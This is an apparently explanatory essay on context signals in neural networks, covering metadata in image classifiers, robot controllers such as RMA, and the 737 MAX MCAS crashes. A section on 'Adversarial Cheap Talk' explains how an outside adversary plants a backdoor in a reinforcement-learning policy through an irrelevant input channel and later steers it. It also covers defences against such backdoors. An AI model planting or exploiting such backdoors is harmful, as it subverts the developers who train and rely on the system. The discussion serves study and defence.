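The signal can also determine the network's weights. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) uses location to generate smaller subnetworks for wildlife monitoring on small devices. Drenkow and colleagues, whose design with a continuous range of models appeared earlier, represent the operating conditions by a number c between 0 and 1, such as the amount of noise in the picture. The network then uses the weights at point t on a curve between two models, with t set equal to c:

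φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₀ + 2t(1 − t) θ_b + t² θ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the models at the two ends, and θ_b is a third set of weights that bends the path between them into a Bézier curve. At t = 0 the network uses θ₀, at t = 1 it uses θ₁, and at t = 0.5 it uses a quarter of θ₀, a quarter of θ₁ and half of θ_b. The paper prints the middle term as 2t(t − 1), which must be a slip, because the shares would then add up to 0 at the midpoint instead of 1.

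At each training step, the computer picks a random t, calculates the weights for that t, tests them on a batch of pictures and adjusts them to reduce the error. Other researchers developed this method for a different purpose, and in their version neither the pictures nor the measure of error depended on t. Drenkow and colleagues changed the method in three ways, each based on a different meaning of context.

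When context means which mistakes are most harmful, t changes the penalty for errors. The researchers divided t's range, from 0 to 1, into one interval for each class of picture, and gave a class extra weight when t fell in its interval. With ten classes, values between 0.3 and 0.4 would favour the fourth. The network became more accurate on the favoured class than a version without the extra weight, and more weight brought a larger gain.

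Context can also mean image quality. The researchers added random noise to the training pictures in proportion to t. The network adapted smoothly from clean pictures to very noisy ones, and did slightly better than the comparison models at some noise levels. In another experiment, the weights depended on two signals, one for noise and one for contrast. Most of the improvement was on pictures with altered contrast.

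Finally, context can mean how common each class is, which changes when a car moves from a city to a motorway. Drenkow and colleagues made high-numbered classes more common at one end of the range and low-numbered classes more common at the other. The network did slightly better than a single fixed model. They suspect that their gains were small because the weights along the curve were too similar.

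In all these experiments, the network received the true value of c. Drenkow and colleagues argue that their networks deserve more trust than a fixed model because training optimises the weights for each context, but that argument depends on c being correct.

The effect of a wrong c would depend on what c represents. If c specifies which mistakes matter, the network would guard against the wrong mistake. Its average accuracy might barely change, so a test of average accuracy alone could miss the problem. If c is the noise level, the network might process a noisy picture with weights meant for clean ones. If c gives the network information about which classes are common, the error can be large. With ten classes, the experiment's formula makes class 8 four times as common as class 2 at one end of the range and a quarter as common at the other. A network that had learned these frequencies exactly,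 but received the signal for the wrong end, would get the odds between the two classes wrong by a factor of 16.

Researchers could measure the damage by testing every true value of c with every reported value. If a correct signal raises accuracy by 1 percentage point compared with a fixed model and a wrong one lowers it by 9, the signal is worth using only if it is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. For a spoofed signal, the designer should look at the worst combination instead of the average. The weights along the curve are similar, which may limit both the damage from a false signal and the gain from a correct one. If researchers manage to make the weights more specialised, both should increase.

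### What a wrong location does

Padilha, Salem and colleagues tested a network with wrong locations in *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (2021). Their network takes an outdoor photograph, a claimed month and hour, and information about the place, and decides whether the claimed time fits the picture. The claimed time is true in half of the test cases and comes from another photograph in the other half, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

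Location helps because snow in December is more plausible in the northern hemisphere than in the southern. With only the picture and the claimed time, the best version of the network was right 67.5 per cent of the time. Adding coordinates raised this to 78.7 per cent, and adding a satellite image of the place and another training task raised it to 81.1 per cent.

The researchers then shifted the latitude or longitude of every test photograph and fetched a satellite image of the new position. They also trained a second version of the network, randomly shifting the locations of half the training photographs by 0.05 to 15 degrees. The table shows the accuracy of both versions as a percentage.

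| Error in location | Trained on true locations | Trained with shifted locations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 75.9 |
| 1 degree | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| 15 degrees | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| 45 degrees | 62.2 | 73.5 |
| 75 degrees | 60.5 | 71.7 |

An error of 1 degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, which hardly affects the seasons or the position of the sun, but it reduced the first network's accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, to slightly less than the 67.5 per cent achieved with no location. Increasing the error to 15 degrees made almost no further difference.

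This pattern suggests that the network was reacting mainly to a mismatch between its inputs, not to a wrong expectation about daylight. Padilha and colleagues offer a similar explanation. After a shift, a photograph of a city might be paired with a satellite image of countryside or coast, and the network could treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. Most of its errors were rejections of true timestamps, when the false input was the location.

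Errors of up to 15 degrees barely affected the second network, and its accuracy stayed above 70 per cent even at 75 degrees, far beyond the shifts in its training. When the location was correct, however, it was 5.2 percentage points less accurate than the first network. Based on the figures in the table, this training improves overall accuracy only if more than about a third of locations are wrong. Shifting a smaller share of the training locations might reduce the loss of accuracy on correct ones. The ski rental problem has a similar trade-off, since protection against a false forecast makes a true one less useful.

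### Missing temperatures

*Metadata augmented deep neural networks for wild animal classification* (Tøn, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of 170,000 pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in Norway, but most of the pictures had no recorded temperature. If the missing values had been set to 0 by default, the network could not have distinguished them from real readings at freezing point, which are not unusual in Norway.

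The researchers looked for a temperature reading from the nearest weather station within 24 hours of the picture. The network received the temperature and a flag that was 1 for a valid reading and 0 for a missing or invalid one, so it could learn to ignore the temperature when the flag was 0.

The flag shows whether there is a reading but not how good the reading is. If a weather station recorded the temperature the night before an afternoon picture, that reading appears to get the same flag as one from the camera itself, and the researchers did not adjust for temperature changes during the day. A flag with more levels, or the age of the reading in hours, would give the network more information.

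The standard image network identified 98.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 98.9 per cent for a version that combined metadata with the picture at an early stage. The second version got roughly 100 more pictures right out of 17,000, or made about a third fewer errors. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flag, because the metadata also included the date, the location and descriptions of the scene, such as "mountain" or "leaves". Another network had produced these descriptions from the same picture, so a dirty lens could spoil both the picture and the descriptions.

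Metadata did not help every design. A network that relied on an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of a picture than others, scored 80.5 per cent without metadata and 79.5 per cent with it.

Using only the metadata, including the scene descriptions, a simple network could tell sheep from wolves 98.9 per cent of the time. This was the best result for any pair of animals, and the best for any group of four was 74.6 per cent. When metadata alone works this well on an easy distinction, training does little to make a network use the animal's appearance.

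### Checking metadata against the picture

A picture can also corroborate its own metadata, because someone who changes a timestamp usually leaves the picture as it was. Changing a timestamp takes only a free program. Padilha and colleagues mention a campaign that spread fear by sharing old terrorism news as if it were recent.

Their network caught more than 75 per cent of false times that were off by at least three months or six hours, but less than 20 per cent of those off by a single month or hour. This helps forgers, who can often choose a false time close to the true one. Further training on small changes to the time made the network better at detecting them, but reduced its overall accuracy from 81.1 to 77.8 per cent.

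The test also makes the network look more useful than it would be on ordinary photographs, because half of the test cases were false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 timestamps are false, and the network judges 81 per cent of both the true and the false ones correctly. It would catch 81 false timestamps but also reject about 1,900 true ones, so only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be correct. At that rate, it could select photographs for a person to examine, but it could not reliably reject them by itself.

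The check also relies on the location, which is usually stored in the same metadata as the time. A forger who wants to pass off a snowy picture taken in Norway in January as one from July could change the coordinates to the mountains of New Zealand, where July is in winter. A cryptographic signature from the camera would expose such changes, but it would not reveal that the camera's clock was wrong.

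The picture gives a rougher check on the place. In *Multi-Modal Geolocation Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks*, Johns, Rounds and Henry (2017) trained networks to estimate where a photograph was taken. One network, which used only the picture and divided the world into 538 regions, placed 39 per cent of photographs within 750 kilometres of the true position and 57 per cent within 2,500 kilometres. For outdoor photographs the figures were 46 and 64 per cent. Newer networks may do better, but a check this accurate would detect a wrong continent far more often than a wrong valley. Johns and colleagues also note that some famous landmarks have replicas elsewhere.

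Johns and colleagues use time to help establish place. The hour when people upload photographs varies with longitude, so a network that is also given the hour, weekday and month of the upload can estimate location better. With these and other metadata, including a user's other photographs, country-level accuracy improved by up to 11 per cent. The metadata stored in image files were less dependable. The researchers report that these are often missing or incomplete, and that a social media account's location may differ from that of a picture it links to.

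### Camera traces in the picture

The camera model, lens settings and file compression all leave faint patterns in an image's pixels, so information about the camera may remain even after a designer removes all metadata from the file. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that vision encoders, which are networks that convert pictures into lists of numbers for other programs, pick up these patterns and rely on them.

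They do so because the patterns correlate with what the pictures show. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land, so a trace of the lens can help a network recognise football during training.

To test this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 22 combinations of compression settings. They assigned one combination to each class of object and varied how often the pictures in that class used it. The stronger the link between class and compression, the more easily a simple classifier could recover the compression settings from the network's output. Resizing, camera make and lens aperture also became easier to recover, although the researchers had not linked them to the classes.

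Strong links made the network worse at recognising objects in the original test pictures. But when the researchers compressed the test pictures in the same pattern as the training pictures, accuracy rose. A network that used the shortcut would therefore score well on an ordinary test if the test pictures came from the same source as the training data. The problem would appear only later, for instance when a messaging service recompressed users' photographs. An attacker could also recompress pictures on purpose, without touching the metadata.

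Changing the colours of training pictures, blurring them and converting some to grey made the network much less sensitive to these traces. The changes also improved its accuracy on unusual pictures of the same objects, from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent for sketches and from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent for a collection of other renditions.

Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to networks that were already trained, and trained the layer to keep a classifier from recovering the compression settings. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces and maintained or slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. On unusual pictures, it helped the most sensitive networks most and sometimes harmed those that had relied little on the traces.

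The traces are useful for some tasks. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues made more sensitive to compression were also better at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs, which depends on fine detail in the pixels. A developer of forensic software may therefore want to keep traces that a developer of a species classifier would try to remove.

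## Robot controllers told about terrain and load

A control policy is a program that takes a robot's observations, such as joint angles, and returns the next action, such as target positions for the motors. Some policies also receive a context signal about friction, payload or motor strength. These conditions affect how the robot should move, but they usually change much more slowly than its joint angles. A designer can have the robot infer them from its own movements instead of supplying them from outside.

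In simulated tests on a four-legged robot, the controller performed almost as well with inferred conditions as with true ones. In another experiment, an attacker who could write to one of a policy's channels could harm or steer the policy through it, even though the channel carried no useful information.

### Why a policy without the signal is cautious

Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to high rewards more likely. To prepare a policy for varied conditions, they can randomly vary the simulated friction, weight and motor strength, a technique called domain randomisation.

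A policy that receives only its current observations must respond the same way whenever they are the same. Suppose long strides are fastest on concrete but cause falls on ice. Without information about the surface, the policy may do best on average by taking short strides everywhere, which wastes time on concrete.

How much worse a policy does without a context signal depends on how much the right actions differ between contexts. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* with a simulated object that a policy had to keep near zero by pushing it. The context was a number that multiplied the effect of each push. When this number was always positive, a policy without the signal did only slightly worse than one with it. When the number could also be negative, the same push moved the object in opposite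 directions in different episodes, and the policy without the signal failed completely.

In another of their tasks, a cart had to balance poles of different lengths. A policy that didn't receive the length could eventually do about as well as those that did, but it needed more than 600,000 training steps to pass an average reward of 400. The policies that received the length passed 400 in fewer than 100,000 steps.

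Domain randomisation may also fail outside the range of conditions used in training. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes tests on a real humanoid robot with modified feet and extra batteries. The policies from every training run with randomised physics collapsed, while those trained with disturbances to the forces at the joints kept walking at a steady speed.

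### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. They trained the controller entirely in simulation, in two stages.

In the first stage, the policy receives the true conditions from the simulator as 17 numbers: three for the load's mass and position, twelve for motor strength, one for friction and one for ground height. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy uses together with the robot's current state and previous action. Training adjusts the network and the policy together to maximise reward, so the eight numbers come to represent how the robot should adapt and need not describe the conditions exactly.

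A real robot has no simulator to supply the true conditions. In the second stage, the researchers therefore trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. This is possible because a robot's joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the conditions. Under a heavy load, for example, a knee may bend further than the policy intended. In symbols:

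z = μ(e)

a = π(x, previous a, z)

ẑ = φ(last 50 states and actions)

Here e is the list of true conditions, z is its compressed form, x is the robot's state and a is its action. The second stage trains φ to minimize the squared difference between ẑ and z. The robot then uses ẑ in place of z.

To collect data for the second stage, the researchers ran the policy on φ's own estimates, including the poor early ones. If they had used the true values, φ would have trained only on examples of good walking, and its estimates might have been unreliable after a stumble. On the real robot, the policy chooses an action 100 times a second using the latest estimate, which φ updates about 10 times a second.

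The table shows results from simulated tests with 3,000 episodes for each method. The conditions varied slightly beyond the training ranges and changed every 100 steps on average.

| Information about conditions | Success rate (%) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| True values, compressed to eight numbers | 76.2 | 1.35 |
| Estimate of the eight numbers (RMA) | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| None, with training on varied conditions | 62.4 | 1.13 |
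| Estimate of the original physical values | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| RMA with the estimating network switched off | 52.1 | 1.15 |

The policy given the true values had a success rate 13.8 percentage points higher than the policy given no information, and the policy using RMA's estimate achieved about 80 per cent of that gain. Kumar and colleagues say the policy without information scored lower because it was too cautious.

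RMA with its estimating network switched off did about 10 points worse than the policy that never had any information. A policy designed around a signal can therefore do worse when the signal fails than one designed without it. Assuming a failed estimate does as much harm as switching the network off, RMA is the better choice only if the estimate works in more than about half of episodes. A badly wrong estimate could do more harm.

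Estimating the physical values directly also worked poorly. Different conditions can affect movement in almost the same way, as a heavier load and weaker motors might, so the robot's recent motion may not show which one is present. The policy doesn't need to distinguish them if both require the same response.

### What the estimate protects against

Like other systems that infer their conditions, RMA has no separate channel through which someone could report a false payload. Its estimate can't stay out of date for long, because it depends only on data from the last half second. An attacker could still pour oil on the floor, but a gait suited to a slippery floor would then be appropriate.

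The researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and covered the robot's feet in plastic. The estimate changed only after the robot began to slip, but it recovered and crossed the sheet in 90 per cent of runs. A correct signal from a map or camera could have warned the robot before the first slip.

The robot succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on steps along a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs. It sometimes fell when a sudden drop or an obstacle that caught several legs left it no time to recover. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reliable robot also needs vision.

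RMA also uses the same joint sensors to observe the robot's state and to estimate its conditions, so a faulty sensor could corrupt both.

### More recent robots

Some recent systems estimate a compressed vector, while others estimate physical quantities such as payload or friction. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists several that estimate payload or friction, including one that also uses the results to assess safety. Its own method estimates the combined force on the robot in three directions, but not the full details of the load.

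Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, had more success with physical quantities than the RMA researchers. They estimated how far each joint could move and how much weight the robot carried. In simulation, policies that used these estimates performed nearly as well as one that received the true values, and so did policies that used compressed estimates. The task was narrower than RMA's, with only two kinds of change to identify, which may explain the difference. Physical estimates are easier for a person to check than compressed ones.

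The tests of the physical estimates used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs 15.7 kilograms. The comparison policy received a fixed description of a standard Go2, and that description was wrong in every test below. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten.

| Change to the robot | Fixed, wrong description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| Front leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0 | 3 |
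| Front leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 2 | 8 |
| Payload of 2.5 kg | 3 | 7 |
| Payload of 5 kg | 0 | 5 |

These results show that a stale context signal can do a lot of damage even when the robot's other sensors still work. Estimation helped in all four cases, but the robot failed seven times out of ten under the tightest limit, so the tests don't fully support the researchers' claim that it can walk stably with a fully locked leg.

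After a sudden change, the network's estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds. The network used the last 20 observations, although about 50 gave the most accurate estimates. A longer record provides more evidence, but it takes more computation and includes more old data after a change.

A controller can also choose from a list of possible faults. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose controller has five models of it, one with all legs working and one for each leg that might be disabled. The controller compares each model's recent predictions with the robot's actual movements and uses the model that fits best. It switches only after a new choice has persisted for three steps, which helps prevent a single odd reading from causing a switch. When the researchers disabled a rear leg on the real robot, it kept its balance and reached its goal without receiving a fault signal.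 With a controller that used only the normal model, the robot fell immediately. The list has no exact model for a robot with two disabled legs.

### How useless messages affect learning

In these systems, the designers controlled what the policy received during training. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies what can happen if an outsider controls part of that input. An adversary adds a few numbers to the observations of a policy, called the victim. The adversary can't hide or alter the other observations, change the environment or the rewards, or see the victim's actions or weights. Within a training run, the same state always produces the same message.

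The message adds no information to the victim's observations, so a perfectly rational victim could ignore it. Lu and colleagues prove that a victim that stores a separate entry for each combination of state and message is immune, provided its initial behaviour doesn't depend on the message, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others. They also prove that any learning method guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, although the adversary may make it take much longer.

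A neural network has no such immunity because it uses the same weights in many situations. The same problem occurs in a simpler program that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its first two inputs are 1 and 0 in situation A, and 0 and 1 in situation B. Its third input is the message. The correct output is 1 in A and −1 in B. All weights start at 0, and after each error the program changes every weight by 0.1 times the error times that weight's input.

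If the message is always 0, the first correction in A raises the output there to 0.1 and leaves the output in B at 0. If the message is always 2, the same correction raises the output to 0.5 in A, but also to 0.4 in B, which is further from the correct answer there. The program can still learn both answers, but corrections for one situation partly undo those for the other. If the message is 2 in A and −2 in B, the message helps, because the correction in A moves the output in B to −0.4, closer to the correct answer.

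Lu and colleagues found both effects in neural networks. They used three simple control tasks and a small version of the video game Breakout:

- Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, with 4 ordinary observations and 2 message numbers
- Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a pendulum, with 3 observations and 2 message numbers
- Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, with 10 observations and 4 message numbers
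- Breakout, with 400 observations and 32 message numbers.

To find harmful messages, the researchers tried many slightly different adversaries, trained new victims with each, and adjusted the adversary toward the versions whose victims earned the lowest rewards. In Cartpole, this took more than 8 million training runs, which finished in two hours on four graphics processors. An attacker therefore needs a good simulation of the victim's task and training, but not access to the particular victim.

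Victims that received the harmful messages did much worse during training than those that received zeros or messages from a random function. When the researchers looked for helpful messages, victims learned faster. In Cartpole, measurements of the changes to the network's weights supported the explanation above. Learning from early parts of an episode interfered with learning from later parts when the messages were harmful, but the two helped each other when the messages were helpful.

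In further tests on Cartpole, adding more numbers to the message did little extra harm. Changing observations that earlier work had identified as unnecessary for the task did about as much harm as adding messages, so an attacker may not need a new channel. Attacks that altered all the ordinary observations did much more damage, but they could also hide information the victim needed.

The researchers also tried an adversary that adapted while the victim was learning. Its messages could include randomness and change during training, which gave it more freedom than the fixed adversary, but the victim eventually learned to ignore it. The fixed adversary did more harm because the researchers had optimised it for the victim's whole course of training.

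### Steering a trained policy

Lu and colleagues then used messages to control victims after training. One adversary sent messages during training, and a second sent them afterwards. The second received a goal that the victim did not, such as a point for the cart to reach, an angle for the pendulum or a different target for the robot arm. The researchers optimised the two adversaries together.

The training messages make the victim's actions depend on the message in a predictable way. For example, the arm might come to move left when a certain number in the message is high, even though that number is irrelevant to its task. This is a backdoor, a response planted in training that an attacker can trigger later. After training, the second adversary can raise the number to make the arm move left.

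The pair of adversaries achieved nearly the best possible scores for their own goals in all three control tasks. The steered victims did almost as well as a policy the researchers had trained that could observe everything and act directly on the attacker's goal, although the second adversary had never practised on those victims.

To isolate the effect of the training messages, the researchers also trained victims with messages from a random function, then let a stronger adversary practise on each finished victim. In Reacher, even this adversary couldn't achieve the maximum score. An attacker who had influenced training could steer the arm better without practice than one who had practised but had not influenced training.

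Measurements in Pendulum help explain this. The researchers trained ten victims with the optimised messages and ten with random ones, then varied the message while keeping the state fixed. With optimised training messages, each victim's actions varied over a much wider range as the message changed, and all ten victims responded in almost the same way, so an attacker could predict how a new victim would respond. An attacker who gains control of the channel only after training may still do harm, but can't count on such a wide and predictable response.

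### Removing, randomising or limiting the channel

Lu and colleagues recommend removing any input that an outsider might control and that experts know the task doesn't need. They didn't test this as a defence, but in Pendulum a victim with no channel learned roughly as well as one whose channel carried only zeros. The channels to remove can be hard to find, because messages that depend on the state may look relevant to the task.

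Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested removing a real robot arm's reading of its own position, with no attacker involved. The arm learned to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, using cameras and the position reading. At other table heights the reading was still correct, but the movements the policy had learned to associate with it were wrong. The results table shows successes out of 30 trials.

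| Treatment of the position reading | 72 cm table | 80 cm table | 90 cm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Included, with random errors in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with wider camera views | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Removing the reading worked best when wider cameras gave the policy the information it needed. When the researchers kept the reading but adjusted it by hand for the height of the table, the arm succeeded in all 30 trials at each height. Removing a useful signal without replacing it makes a policy less reliable, and the uninformed walking policy did succeed less often.

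Adding random errors to the reported table height during training helped less than removing the reading. The errors were at most 5 centimetres, but the tables used in testing were either 8 centimetres lower or 10 centimetres higher than in training. Larger errors might have covered these changes, but they could also have made the reading less useful at the original height.

A developer could replace the messages in a channel like the one in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* with new random numbers at every training step, so that the victim couldn't learn to associate them with states or actions. Lu and colleagues didn't test this. Their random messages came from a fixed function of the state. These messages weakened the attack in Reacher, but they could also affect learning, as in Pendulum, where victims that received them did better than victims that received zeros.

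Beukman and colleagues tested a way to limit how much a context signal affects a policy. Most policies receive the signal in the same list as their other observations. In this design, a separate network receives the signal and generates the weights for a small adapter inside the policy. The main network processes the ordinary observations, and the adapter modifies the result.

The researchers added irrelevant numbers to the context, set to 1 during training and 0 during testing. One extra number made little difference. With more of them, the usual design became much worse at balancing the pole, while the performance of the policy with an adapter remained fairly stable. That policy did better with 100 irrelevant numbers than the usual design did with 20. Results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot. They were also similar in the pole task when the irrelevant numbers varied slightly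 around 1 in training and 0 in testing.

The failure of the usual design shows that a useless channel can harm a policy even without an attacker in training, because the channel's value changes later. But the adapter gives little protection when a relevant signal is wrong. With noisy or incorrect context, its performance fell to about the level of the usual design. It tolerated values wrong by a factor of two or three, but not values orders of magnitude too large. Limiting the permitted range could exclude such extreme values, but not false values within the range. Beukman and colleagues didn't test the adapter against an adversary that chose messages during training.

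If an attacker may already have influenced training, a developer can look for backdoors in the finished policy. Lu and colleagues suggest checking for inputs unlike those in training, but an attacker can choose a trigger that looks normal. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes such a trigger in the full version of Breakout. The trigger defeated an earlier method for removing backdoors that had worked against a simpler trigger. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes checking each state for a trigger while the policy runs, without access to the policy's weights. The method needs a test environment free of triggers, so a developer who can't keep the attacker out of that environment can't rely on it.

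## Aircraft and cars misled by sensors and satellite positions

Aircraft and cars act on signals about their own condition, such as the angle at which air meets the wings or a position worked out from satellites. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on a false reading from one sensor while a second sensor on the same aircraft gave a very different one. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning, but a learned controller that used a single reading in the same way would have the same weakness.

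Nobody falsified the sensor readings in those crashes. Satellite positions are easier to falsify, because anyone with a suitable radio transmitter can send false signals to the receiver.

### What MCAS did with one reading

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explains that these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, including the approach to a stall. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

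MCAS needed the angle of attack to determine whether the aircraft was in one of these manoeuvres. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing, so MCAS could not act until the crew had retracted them.

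The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of the nose and two flight-control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, using the angle from the sensor on its own side. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. The other sensor's reading was available on board, but MCAS did not use it.

A false reading could also trigger MCAS repeatedly. Pilots can trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser, with an electric switch on the control wheel. Using this switch stopped MCAS and reset it. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, by up to 2.5 degrees. The designers had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to balance each time. A pilot who trimmed only briefly reversed just part of the MCAS movement but still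 reset the system, which allowed it to activate again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by an amount that did not depend on its current position, so errors could add up. The stabiliser could travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two full commands without correction would have taken it to its limit.

### Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right from the take-off run until the end of the recording.

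An engineer had installed that sensor the day before. The previous one had been unreliable in the cold, and warning flags had appeared on the captain's display in place of his speed and altitude. The replacement removed the flags but introduced a worse fault, because it gave the aircraft steady, plausible readings that were wrong. KNKT concluded that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement, and noted that one wrongly set switch on the shop's test equipment could have caused such an error. Boeing's tests showed that the check required after installation would have exposed the error, but investigators could not establish that the engineer had done the check properly.

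Another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening with the same false reading. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had run continuously. The aircraft's log mentioned neither this nor the steps the crew had taken, so the next crew lacked the information that would have helped them most.

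On the final flight, the nose-down commands began when the flaps came up. The captain extended the flaps again, but they were later retracted, and MCAS activated 21 times over about the next five minutes. The captain countered each activation with the trim switch and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer without saying how much he had been trimming. The table shows the next four commands. On the trim scale, 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down, and the stabiliser stood at 5.4 before the first command.

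| Time since first command (seconds) | Length of command (seconds) | Trim setting reached | First officer's nose-up trim (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 27 | 8 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 43 | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

By the end of this sequence, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds for brief efforts with both hands. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

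The same false angle reading had corrupted the captain's speed and altitude readings, so the crew faced several alarms at once with no message identifying the cause. The MAX should have displayed an alert when the two angle readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. But a software error had tied the alert to an optional display that only about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing had found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

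The first officer looked for corroboration by asking the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The controller replied 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 and the first officer's showed 1,040. The reply seemed to come from a separate source, but it contained no new information because the radar system receives its altitude from the aircraft's own transmitter.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

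The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. According to the Ethiopian accident investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), both angle sensors read normally during take-off. Shortly after the aircraft left the ground, the left reading rose to 35.7 degrees and then, within three quarters of a second, to 74.5 degrees. The right reading never exceeded 15.3 degrees in that period.

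Other systems acted on the false angle before MCAS did. One computer used it to calculate the lowest safe speed, and the result was higher than the aircraft's indicated speed. The autopilot, which the crew had managed to engage for 32 seconds, lowered the nose to gain speed. Later, the calculated minimum speed exceeded the aircraft's maximum permitted speed, and no alert or validity check detected the contradiction.

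After the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1. The captain trimmed up for two seconds, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. This time he trimmed up for nine seconds. A third MCAS command had no effect on the stabiliser, so the crew had apparently used the cut-out switches, as the first officer had suggested.

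The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3, well nose-down of neutral. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. The crew then restored electric power to the stabiliser but trimmed nose-up only briefly, and a fourth MCAS command moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1. The recording ended 23 seconds after that command began, with the aircraft descending at more than 33,000 feet a minute.

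Investigators disagree about the sensor and about the pilots. The American accident investigator, the NTSB, attributes the false reading to an impact, most likely with a bird, that broke off the sensor's vane, and complains that the Ethiopian report omitted the evidence for this. The NTSB also notes that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation gave more weight to the pilots' performance than to the design. These disputes matter for responsibility, but MCAS would have received the same false number from a bird strike as from an internal defect.

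The two faults would have needed different checks. A jump to 74.5 degrees in under a second is implausible for an airliner, so software could probably have rejected that reading without a second sensor. The Lion Air reading was harder to reject by itself. At one point the left sensor showed 18 degrees and the right one minus 3, and only comparing the two made the error obvious.

### Why one sensor seemed sufficient

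Boeing classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing had classed it as "hazardous", a more severe category, the limit would have been once in 10 million flight hours, and meeting that limit usually requires two sensors.

The sensor rarely failed. KNKT reports 25 activations of the stick shaker on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. Most were due to angle sensors. From the MAX fleet's much shorter record, the investigators estimated one failure per million hours of sensor use, based on a single failure. Both rates were well within the limit for a major failure, but the estimate of how much harm a false reading would do was wrong.

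For that estimate, Boeing followed official guidance and assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but MCAS ran for 10 seconds before he used the trim switch. KNKT considers the delay understandable because he was responding to a heavy column and had never heard of MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling back.

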